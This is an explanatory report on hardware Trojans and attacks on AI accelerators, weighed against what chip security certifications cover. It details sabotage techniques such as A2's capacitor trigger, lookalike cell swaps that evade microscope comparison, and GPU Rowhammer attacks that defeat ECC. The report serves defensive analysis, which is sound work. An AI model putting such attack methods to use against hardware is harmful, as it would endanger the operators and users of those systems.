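Intel's original generator complied with FIPS 140-2, and FIPS 140-3 testing might not expose the sabotaged version. The laboratory's entropy assessment covers the noise source, which the Trojan does not change. Testing with NIST's vectors would be more likely to detect the Trojan, because it checks the complete output for many known inputs, and a frozen key would produce wrong outputs. But Intel left test ports out of the generator to protect its secrets, so a laboratory could not easily feed known inputs into a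 finished chip. It would probably run the vectors on a simulation of the unmodified design.

The second Trojan changes no output, so functional tests cannot find it. Becker and colleagues took an encryption circuit built to resist side-channel attacks and altered two gates so that they draw extra power for certain data. Someone who knows about the change can work out the secret key from the circuit's power use, while the usual side-channel attacks work no better than before.

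### A Trojan in the gaps of a processor

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, had a sabotaged chip manufactured. Engineers normally fill only 60 to 70 per cent of a chip's logic area with cells, because the wiring needs room. The researchers put their Trojan into a gap in the OR1200, a simple open-source processor, on a 65-nanometre process. (Such figures name generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.)

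The trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and the charge leaks away when the wire stops switching. If the wire switches often enough in quick succession, the capacitor's voltage crosses a threshold, and the Trojan sets the bit that gives a program full control of the processor. One version uses a wire that switches when a program divides by zero. An attacker's program can do this repeatedly, which normal software has little reason to do.

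The trigger measures about 6.4 by 2 micrometres, and the whole Trojan takes up less than 0.08 per cent of a 2.1-square-millimetre chip. An equivalent in ordinary digital logic needed 91 cells. The Trojan's small size makes it hard to measure. It delays the tapped wire by 1.2 picoseconds, or 0.03 per cent of a clock cycle. In simulation, the trigger drew at most half a microwatt. The processor used roughly 17 to 24 milliwatts when running programs, and the readings varied by 3 microwatts.

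The attack worked on all ten chips the researchers tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never triggered it. Five programs are a small sample of normal use, and a GPU is far more complicated than an OR1200.

The researchers also had the advantage of knowing the design. A foundry employee would have only the layout, and would first have to work out which wire to tap and which bit to change. Yang and colleagues did find the right bit in a version of the circuit without meaningful names, by running programs that made it change at known moments, so the missing names would slow an attacker down but probably not stop one. Designers can also make the attack harder. *T-TER* (2019) proposes defending against A2-type Trojans by laying out the chip's wiring to make tampering evident.

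### Comparing a chip with its design files

A Trojan that electrical tests miss is still physically present in the chip, so it might be visible under a good enough microscope. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes how a team in Germany led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker tried this on four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. The team ground and etched each chip to reach its lowest layers, photographed them with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the layout, one standard cell at a time.

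Nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so one of the examiners' colleagues, who had designed the chips, changed the design files instead. The examiners did not know what the changes were or where they were. They found 37 of the 40 changes. Their software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one per 3,000 cells.

All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, the most modern one tested, and all three were changes that swapped one logic cell for another. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* lists 24 such swaps, six on each chip, so the examiners missed half of those on the 28-nanometre chip.

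The imaging is slow and delicate. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 images, and on the 28-nanometre chip a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Walendy, e7p and Becker note in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that the imaging requires advanced laboratory equipment, but ordinary computers are enough for the analysis. In a later version of the analysis, a laptop and a human reviewer together took about five hours for the 90-nanometre chip and 26 hours for the 28-nanometre one.

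The method also destroys the chip. X-rays can image an intact chip in detail, but so far this has required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared light passes through silicon and doesn't require a synchrotron, but it shows much less detail.

### Cells that look alike

The Bochum team hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would eliminate the misses at 28 nanometres. *Invisible Inversions*, published in 2026, tested part of this idea on the same images. Its method records only the positions of the vias, the small metal posts that connect a cell to the wiring above it. The researchers averaged 50 examples of each type of cell to remove dust and noise, then checked which type each cell most resembled.

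| Process | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 | Pairs of cells with identical vias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The new method found every swap, including the three that the earlier one had missed, without machine learning. The software raised many false alarms on the 65-nanometre images because it misidentified bright spots as vias.

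The last column shows that some cells with different functions have their vias in exactly the same places. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. A sharper image of the same layer would show the same pattern, so software that compares via positions could not tell these cells apart. The original experiment did not reveal this problem because the team had not deliberately chosen cells that look alike.

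To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers altered the layout of Ibex, another small open-source processor. Two swaps at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, were enough to make it treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture this design, and it has no trigger, so anyone who ran a program that should have been refused access would notice the fault. A version that stayed dormant would need many more swaps, giving an examiner more chances to find one.

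Electron microscopes can also reveal doping, which would distinguish some of the lookalikes and might expose Trojans like those of Becker and colleagues. *Invisible Inversions* predicts that producing uniform images of this kind across a whole chip would be expensive. Another option is to remove layers from the front and photograph the lowest metal wiring. Researchers are training machine-learning models to turn these pictures into shapes that software can compare with a layout, but this work is unfinished. The wiring of some opposite pairs is also nearly identical.

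A chip designer has a much easier remedy, which is to avoid the lookalike cells. Banning nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre processor increased its area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker at the foundry could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belongs in the design. A buyer cannot apply this remedy to an existing GPU.

### Tests that leave the chip intact

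Most buyers would prefer a nondestructive test, such as side-channel fingerprinting, in which an examiner compares a chip's power use, heat or signal delays with those of a reference chip. Yang and colleagues consider this effective against large Trojans in simple circuits where the examiner can try every input. Their Trojan drew less power than the random variation in their readings. A Trojan drawing half a microwatt would account for about a billionth of the power used by a GPU that draws several hundred watts.

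Fingerprinting also requires a reference chip known to be clean. If a foundry has altered every chip, the reference contains the Trojan too and has the same fingerprint. The examiner would first have to confirm by microscope that chips from the same batch are clean, which involves all the difficulties of imaging.

*COVERT* (2026) tries to expose Trojans in off-the-shelf chips by statistically activating events inside the processor. This approach suits buyers, who rarely have the design files. It has a reasonable chance of exposing a Trojan whose trigger depends on unusual combinations of ordinary events, but very little chance if the trigger requires a single 64-bit value. *Invisible Inversions* recommends routine functional and power tests because they are cheap, but not as a replacement for physical inspection.

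### An accelerator under the microscope

None of these experiments used a chip comparable to an AI accelerator. TSMC makes the H100's compute die on a 4-nanometre-class process, several generations newer than that of the 28-nanometre chip, which was the most difficult. Each square millimetre of the die holds about 98 million transistors. *Invisible Inversions* predicts that lookalike cells will become more common as features shrink, although it bases this on a single set of cells at 28 nanometres.

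A microscope that records one point for every 5-nanometre square and captures 10 million points a second would need about 38 days of continuous scanning to cover one layer of the H100's 814-square-millimetre die. A laboratory could divide the work among several microscopes, so a government or a large company could scan one die.

Checking the false alarms by hand would be slow but feasible. If a quarter of the H100's 80 billion transistors belong to standard cells with ten transistors each, the die has 2 billion cells. At the Bochum team's rate of one false alarm in 3,000 cells, the software would wrongly flag about 670,000. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need around 1,850 hours, roughly a working year. The false-alarm rate was higher at 28 nanometres than on the older chips, so this estimate is probably too low.

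The A2 trigger would cover about one part in 64 million of the H100's die, and its equivalent on a modern process would be even smaller. The examiner therefore has to photograph the whole die, unless they know which circuits an attacker would need to reach.

The package also contains many dies besides the compute die. If each of the H100's five memory stacks has eight memory dies and a base die, the stacks add 45 dies. To check them, the examiner would need design files from the memory maker, which has no obvious reason to share those files with a customer. Some newer accelerators also have more than one compute die. Even images of every die in the package would not cover the circuit board.

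### How many chips to examine

Because the examination destroys the chip, nobody can inspect a GPU and then use it. A buyer can only examine some chips and draw conclusions about the others. If a share *p* of a large batch is altered, and the test never misses an altered chip, the chance of finding at least one among *n* randomly chosen chips is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of chips altered | Chips needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one among ten chips |
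|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 65% |
| 1% | 299 | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.1% |

At an illustrative price of $30,000 per GPU, the 299 chips would cost about $9 million. Scanning one layer of their compute dies on one microscope would take 31 years, at 38 days per chip. If alterations were rarer, affecting ten of a buyer's 10,000 GPUs, the buyer would have to destroy about 2,600 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

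How many chips a buyer needs to test depends on how the attacker works. A foundry prints chips from masks, so a change to the layout normally appears in every chip. In that case *p* is 1 and testing a single chip is enough. Sampling becomes expensive when the attacker alters only some of the chips, for example by running a few wafers with different masks or swapping devices on their way to one customer. A targeted attack takes more effort, but an intelligence service might prefer it because altering fewer chips lowers the chance of discovery.

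The formula also assumes a perfect test. If 1 per cent of chips are altered and the test independently misses half of them, the buyer needs to sample 598 chips instead of 299. But misses are often not independent. If the attacker has swapped one cell for another that looks identical, the examiner will miss the swap in every chip, and a larger sample does not help.

### Backdoors in the design and the Actel dispute

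Comparing a chip with its design files checks whether the foundry built what the designer specified. If the design already contains a backdoor, the chip will match the files and the examiner will find nothing wrong. *Invisible Inversions* excludes this case by assuming that the finished design is clean. Finding such a backdoor requires reading the design itself, which Common Criteria evaluators do for a sample of it at EAL4 and above.

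Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) made a much-discussed claim about a feature of this kind in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*. They examined the ProASIC3, a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. Actel, an American company that Microsemi later took over, launched the chip in 2005. According to the manufacturer, it had military uses.

The researchers sent commands through the chip's debug port while recording its power use, and found undocumented functions protected by a secret key. They estimated that ordinary equipment would take 2,000 years to extract the key from the power readings, but their own, more sensitive equipment did it in 32 hours. The key opened a factory test and debug mode, but copying a customer's design out of the chip took further reverse engineering.

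An early draft became public by accident, and some news reports and blogs turned it into a story about Chinese manufacturers planting backdoors in American military chips. Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) objected that there was no evidence of Chinese involvement or malice, and that developers often leave debugging features in products by mistake. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denies blaming China and says that Microsemi confirmed the feature was the factory test interface.

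Microsemi disputed that the feature was a deliberate backdoor. In a statement reported in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said the test facility is disabled in every device it ships and nobody can access it on a customer's programmed chip without the customer's passcode. SecurityWeek pointed out that this did not establish what sort of device the researchers had tested.

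Both the researchers and Microsemi describe a factory test feature, but they disagree about how well Microsemi had locked it. The innocent explanation of its origin is more convincing, because the researchers found traces of the feature in Actel's design software, where a saboteur at a foundry could hardly have put them.

The motive makes little practical difference to customers. Skorobogatov and Woods say that chips of the same type usually share keys, so an attacker who extracts one could probably use it on many devices, and Microsemi cannot patch silicon it has already sold. They also concede that an outsider cannot tell a Trojan, a backdoor and an undocumented feature apart. A microscope comparison would not have exposed these functions, because they were part of the design. The debug-port test in the US server profile would probably have missed them too, because it uses only documented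 commands.

### Trojans in the field

There is very little public evidence of malicious circuits in chips that people have bought. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. According to Communications of the ACM, the danger was theoretical until Yang and colleagues built A2, a research chip they sabotaged themselves. Neither the Actel feature nor the alleged backdoor in NVIDIA's H20 GPU, which NVIDIA denies, is a confirmed Trojan.

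One likely reason is that attackers have easier options. Malicious firmware can achieve many of the same aims as a hidden circuit, costs less, and can be changed or removed later. Someone who alters a chip's layout must commit to a plan long before the chip reaches its target, and leaves evidence that nobody can erase remotely.

But few people have looked for hardware Trojans. An examiner needs the design files, an expensive laboratory and chips to destroy, and most buyers have none of these. Milos Prvulovic, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Communications of the ACM that most people, even among security researchers, had not questioned the integrity of hardware. An intelligence service that found a Trojan might also prefer to keep it secret. The public record is therefore consistent with either no Trojans or a few well-placed ones, and it provides no usable estimate of *p*.

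### Whether any certification requires such an inspection

None of the three certifications requires anyone to compare a finished chip with its layout at any level, including Level 4 of FIPS 140-3. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would see records of such a comparison only if the company had chosen to do one.

Of the three certifications, Common Criteria comes closest to checking for hardware Trojans. In the toughest smartcard evaluations, the laboratory may have both the layout, under ADV_IMP, and an opened chip, which is much of what it would need to search for one. But it opens the chip to find out whether an outsider could extract secrets, and no Common Criteria requirement, including the one on site security (ALC_DVS), obliges it to compare the chip's cells with the layout.

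Even if a scheme added this inspection, the vendor would normally supply the samples. A Trojan in the masks would also be in those samples, so the laboratory might find it. But if a foundry altered only the wafers meant for one customer, the laboratory could receive clean chips.

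## Attacks on AI accelerators compared with what their certificates cover

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan in a commercial accelerator, but researchers have found many ordinary weaknesses in accelerators and the servers around them. Five cases from 2022 to 2026 are a useful test of the certificates because the attackers needed very different kinds of access, from running a short program to breaking into NVIDIA's network.

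### Data left behind in GPU memory

When several people share a GPU, one person's program may run straight after another's. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear a small, fast region called local memory between programs, so the next program could read whatever the previous one had left there. Google confirmed the same problem in some GPUs from Imagination.

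The attacker needs only permission to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. On AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card, each run of the attack program recovered about 5.5 megabytes, roughly all of the local memory. When the victim used a language model with 7 billion parameters, 181 megabytes leaked per question, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. Reconstructing the answer this way requires the model's weights to be public, because the attacker has to identify the model and repeat its final calculation. Reconstructing answers from a company's secret model would be harder, although data would still leak.

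By February 2024, Imagination had released a fix, Qualcomm had fixed some devices, and Apple had fixed its newest chips but apparently not the M2 MacBook Air. AMD confirmed that its devices were still affected and was considering what to do. NVIDIA and Arm said theirs were not affected. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that NVIDIA had improved its GPUs because earlier academic papers reported similar leaks in them.

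### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. A program that repeatedly reads one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets the program alter data that it has no permission to write. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and also available in clouds.

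The attack produced only eight bit flips, but one flip in each of five image-recognition models was enough to reduce accuracy by between 56 and 80 per cent. A 16-bit weight includes an exponent that sets its magnitude. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

The attack worked only if the attacker shared the GPU with the victim and error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores a few extra bits with the data so that the memory system can repair small errors. The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack in January 2025. NVIDIA advised customers to switch ECC on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

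Stronger attacks followed within about a year. The flip counts below are for the A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result | Works with ECC on |
|---|---:|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined model accuracy | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the host computer | No |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of the host computer | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host computer | Yes |

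In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) aimed the bit flips at page tables, which determine the memory each program may use. This gave an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory. The program could then steal secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography, or reduce a model's accuracy to zero by altering one instruction. It could also take over the host computer. The IOMMU, which limits the parts of the host's memory that a device can reach, did not prevent this, because NVIDIA's driver trusted some data that the GPU could write.

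ECC would have blocked GPUBreach, but the researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards. ECC can slow these GPUs by up to 10 per cent and uses about 6 per cent of their memory. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC by producing far more flips. On these cards, ECC can repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte group and detect two, but it may repair three wrongly. If *n* flips land at random among *m* groups, about *n*² / (2*m*) groups will contain two. GPUHammer's eight flips therefore had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including such a pair. On an RTX A5000, the most vulnerable card, GPUThor produced about 94,000 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, which contains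 16.8 million groups. The formula predicts about 265 pairs, and *GPUThor* reports 306, as well as two groups with three flips.

The researchers could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because the provider that rented them the other cards did not offer the setting. The attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the GPU until someone reset it. If recovery takes 20 minutes, as it can in a cloud, the GPU is unavailable for a quarter of the time. After four days of preparation, the researchers could gain control of the GPU's memory in under two minutes and from there take over the host. This worked with the IOMMU on when they used one rare triple flip, but double flips required the IOMMU to be off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports the takeover on four types of card with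 ECC on, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.

According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA's new guidance from August 2026 recommends ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors, and data-centre products where customers need higher assurance. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

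### TEE.fail and the server's main processor

The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device that fits between the server's memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The device cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. A dishonest cloud operator already has the server and administers its software, though a thief would find these requirements difficult to meet.

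Intel and AMD server processors encrypt data before sending it to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can learn to recognise particular values. Researchers used this to recover a secret key from Intel's attestation system, on a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign reports stating that an unprotected machine was protected. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

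The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own, and the software they tested accepted it. They did not break the GPU itself. A customer would have received valid reports for both the processor and the GPU while the AI work ran without any protection. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that confidential computing on the H100 depends on a trusted Intel or AMD processor.

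Intel and AMD both exclude this attack from the threats their products are meant to resist. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, and Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that an update could not correct the memory encryption on existing processors. Some services have responded by checking that a server is in a known data centre.

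NVIDIA excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic" ones as a goal, and their examples are devices that intercept PCIe or DDR memory traffic, which closely matches TEE.fail's equipment. But Intel or AMD encrypts the server's memory, so NVIDIA's goal depends on a protection that those companies do not promise.

### Debug access and management controllers

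An eight-GPU NVIDIA board has its own management controller, a small computer that monitors and updates the GPUs. The server has another, the baseboard management controller, which technicians can use to administer the machine remotely. *CVE-2024-0114* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in boards with H100-generation GPUs. Someone with administrator access to the server's controller could also gain it on NVIDIA's controller, and might then run code, read or alter data, or shut the system down.

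OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 and classifies it under CWE-1244, a category for unsafe debug access. GCVE (2025) lists several affected firmware releases, from 1.3.0 to 1.5.0. NVIDIA had released updates by March 2025, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025).

The next generation had similar problems. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23337* describes the same route between the two controllers in NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. The flaw has a severity score of 6.7 and is not known to have been exploited. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* reported a low-severity flaw involving debug modes in a B300 microcontroller. A patch was available.

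These flaws may be less serious for customers who use confidential computing. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that, in this mode, H100-generation and Blackwell GPUs block every management path to customers' data and disable a common hardware debug port. If the block works as described, an intruder on the management controller could stop the GPU but not read what it is processing.

Another flaw affects the GPU's own start-up firmware. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* reports that an attacker could set an unsafe debug level and perhaps make the system unavailable. The severity is only 4.2, but the flaw affects every H100-generation release up to 1.7.1. If the H100's FIPS 140-3 certificate names one of those releases, the certified configuration contains a known flaw. According to NVIDIA (2025), confidential computing on the H100 now requires at least version 1.8.0.

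### Stolen signing certificates

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and began publishing stolen files, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys, which NVIDIA had used for Windows software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows would still load some drivers signed with them to stay compatible with old hardware. Within days, security researchers found malware that carried NVIDIA's signature.

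NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information. There is no public evidence that they obtained the keys that sign GPU firmware, so the H100's secure boot was probably unaffected. But the theft shows that intruders can reach signing keys even at a company with strong reasons to protect them. A stolen firmware key would be much more dangerous, because a GPU would accept firmware signed with it as genuine.

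### The five cases against the three certifications

None of the attacked parts is known to have held a certificate that covered the weakness, so the table shows what would probably have happened if the makers had submitted their products for certification. The Common Criteria results are based on the US profile for servers, the nearest available. The ISO/IEC 27001 results are based on a hypothetical certificate that covers the relevant work, held by the cloud operator in the Rowhammer, TEE.fail and management-controller cases and by the maker in the other two.

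| Case | FIPS 140-3: in scope? | Caught? | Common Criteria: in scope? | Caught? | ISO/IEC 27001: in scope? | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | No | No | Partly | Unlikely | Partly | No |
| Rowhammer on GPUs | Not below Level 4 | No | Doubtful | Unlikely | Partly | Only a missing defence |
| TEE.fail | No | No | No | No | Partly | Only weak access control |
| Management-controller flaw | No | No | Yes | Possibly | Partly | Only a missing update |
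| Stolen signing certificates | No | No | No | No | Yes | Possibly |

FIPS 140-3 covers these attacks poorly because they bypassed the cryptography. It requires a module to erase keys, but LeftoverLocals exposed customers' conversations. A management controller would normally be outside the cryptographic boundary, so the certificate wouldn't cover it. The processor's encryption circuit in TEE.fail performs AES correctly, so it would still pass the test vectors. An encryption library could hold a valid certificate and still lose its keys to GPUBreach, because software modules depend on the computer to keep other programs out of their memory.

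Level 4 addresses deliberately induced faults, and Rowhammer is arguably one. But the faults that ISO/IEC lists come from sources such as lasers and brief voltage changes. For Level 4 to cover Rowhammer, a tester would have to count memory access as another source, and the GPU's memory would have to be inside the boundary. The H100 has a Level 2 certificate, so these conditions don't apply to it.

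Nobody in the table's five cases made a GPU run firmware that NVIDIA had not signed. Intruders usually take the easiest route, so this is mild evidence that the signature checks work. FIPS 140-3 deserves credit here because its laboratories examine those checks when they are inside the cryptographic boundary.

Common Criteria is most likely to help with the management-controller flaw. Several of NVIDIA's flaws involved debug access, and the server profile's debug-port test might have revealed that access, unless using it required an undocumented command.

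A Common Criteria laboratory could also have caught LeftoverLocals quite easily. The standard's catalogue includes a requirement to clear memory before another user receives it. If a GPU maker had claimed this requirement for local memory in its security target, the evaluator could have written known values with one program and looked for them with another. Sorensen and Khlaaf's attack programs can be shorter than ten lines. The server profile covers a similar threat, customers spying on each other through side channels, but an evaluator would still have to think of checking the GPU's small local memory.

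The server profile excludes TEE.fail and the certificate theft, because it assumes a trustworthy administrator and a secure root signing credential.

An ISO/IEC 27001 audit that included code signing would examine how the maker protected its signing keys, including old ones. The 2022 theft involved expired certificates, which a company can easily overlook and an auditor checking only a sample could also miss. Still, the audit is more likely than product testing to reveal poor key protection before a theft.

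For a cloud operator, the same audit could show whether staff act on hardware makers' warnings. Annex A includes controls on technical vulnerabilities and secure configuration, so an auditor might notice that ECC was off after NVIDIA had told customers to turn it on, or that a management controller still ran old firmware. The auditor would not discover the underlying flaw. Against TEE.fail, good locks and visitor logs protect customers from an outsider or a single dishonest technician, but not from an operator that decides to spy on them.

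The date of an assessment limits what any of the three certifications can cover. A laboratory that examined an A6000 in 2024 would have had no published example of Rowhammer on such a card. A laboratory that examined the card in early 2026 could reasonably have concluded that ECC was a sufficient defence. GPUThor would have shown that conclusion to be wrong within months, although the hardware had not changed.

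### The H100, Blackwell, Instinct and TPU

The Rowhammer results do not transfer directly to the largest data-centre accelerators. GPUThor produced bit flips on four NVIDIA Ampere-generation workstation cards, but on none of the tested GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. The H100 uses such memory. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* also notes that H100-generation and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically.

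That is encouraging, but these GPUs may not be immune. GPUHammer cites laboratory work in which bits flipped in an older generation of high-bandwidth memory after a row was activated about 20,000 times. GPUThor adds that NVIDIA's server GPUs still use ECC of the same basic strength, so a triple flip could get through if someone found a way to cause one. Rowhammer attacks on ordinary processors have already flipped bits in DDR5 memory chips with built-in error correction. Some Blackwell GPUs can replace a faulty section of memory after repeated errors, which would slow but not prevent an attack that relies on detected errors.

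The H100's confidential computing has a known limitation that nobody has publicly exploited. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, systems joining eight of these GPUs cannot change their encryption keys while a virtual machine is running. An attacker with administrator or physical access could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it, so NVIDIA advises customers to decide how much use of one key they can accept and restart the virtual machine to get new keys. In the same release, single Blackwell GPUs could not change keys during use either. One Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, unlike the H100, encrypts data on its way to the card's memory chips.

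Much less has been published about attacks on AMD's Instinct and Google's TPU. The four Rowhammer attacks all targeted NVIDIA GPUs, and LeftoverLocals took its detailed measurements on an AMD consumer card. An RTX A6000 is comparatively cheap, and researchers can install it in their own computers and modify its driver. They have fewer opportunities to do this with a TPU, which most customers can use only through Google's cloud. The shortage of published attacks on Instinct and the TPU is therefore weak evidence that they are more secure.

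## What governments, makers and researchers ask of certificates, and what could fill the gaps

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 GPU. NVIDIA made the H20, a weaker relative of the H100, for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator feared someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting proof.

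### The evidence in the H20 dispute

The regulator's statement contained no technical evidence. An English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) shows that it relied on US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and on American AI experts' description of NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The lawmakers' demand is weak evidence that the chips have such features, and may even suggest that they don't, because lawmakers would have had less reason to demand a feature the chips already had. The experts' remark is partly right. GPUs of this generation can prove their identity with a signed report, and software can use that report to estimate where a chip is. But someone has to run the software, and it doesn't give anyone hidden access to the chip.

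NVIDIA offered no technical evidence either. A spokesperson told a Chinese newspaper that its chips contain no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* repeats the denial and argues that a backdoor would be foolish. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The example explains why a sensible company would not want a backdoor, but does not show that the H20 lacks one. The post also recommends "independent validation" and compliance with security standards, but names no certificate, laboratory or test result. Even the H100 was still in laboratory testing for FIPS 140-3 at the time.

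Buyers could have tested part of the allegation themselves. A GPU has no internet connection of its own, so a location report or shutdown command would have to pass through the server, where the owner can monitor the traffic. If the chip needed regular permission from NVIDIA to keep working, it would stop on a server with no outside connection. Neither test would expose a switch triggered only by a rare signal hidden in ordinary data.

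A certificate would not have settled the matter. A FIPS 140-3 laboratory would have examined only what was inside the boundary NVIDIA chose. The US government also helps to run the FIPS 140-3 programme, so its certificate would hardly have reassured a regulator worried about American lawmakers. The US Common Criteria profile for servers assumes that the developers are not hostile, which was the point in dispute. A Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4 or above would have been more useful, because evaluators could have looked for undocumented commands in the source code. But it would have covered only one version of the firmware, and NVIDIA could add a shutdown function to any later version.

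### What followed

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a backdoor in the H20 since then. China had already restricted an American chip maker over security concerns. The regulator opened a review of the memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products, according to Geopolitechs.

The trade dispute soon moved on to a more powerful chip, the H200. In December 2025, the US government agreed to let NVIDIA sell it to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US government had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) describes the Chinese government as slow to approve purchases. Fear of backdoors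 may be one reason, but Beijing also wants customers for its own chip makers. NVIDIA has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Some Chinese institutions with military ties have kept buying anyway. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles, but the chips were for its management school, so the purchase does not show that it would trust them with weapons research. It does suggest that an unproven allegation has not deterred every buyer.

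### Certificates as a baseline

Makers and government buyers mostly treat certificates as a necessary minimum. A ministry or hospital cannot read a GPU's source code, and every vendor claims its product is secure. A common standard gives buyers something to write into a contract, and an outside laboratory screens out products that fail basic tests. US federal agencies apply this most strictly, since NIST regards unvalidated cryptography as giving no protection. NVIDIA's post on backdoors similarly presents outside validation as one of several layers of security.

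This position is reasonable for accidental flaws in cryptography, which the prescribed tests are good at finding, but it is harder to apply to accelerators. NVIDIA sold the H100 for more than three and a half years before the chip had a certificate, and most competing accelerators have none under their own names. Buyers who needed the chips evidently did not treat certification as a minimum.

Critics object that the certificates cover the wrong part of the product and rely too much on its maker. An AI company wants to protect model weights and users' conversations, which are in the compute cores and memory, but a certificate may cover only a small circuit that checks signatures. The maker decides what the certificate covers, writes the documents and pays the testing laboratory. Other researchers have also criticised the laboratories' incentives.

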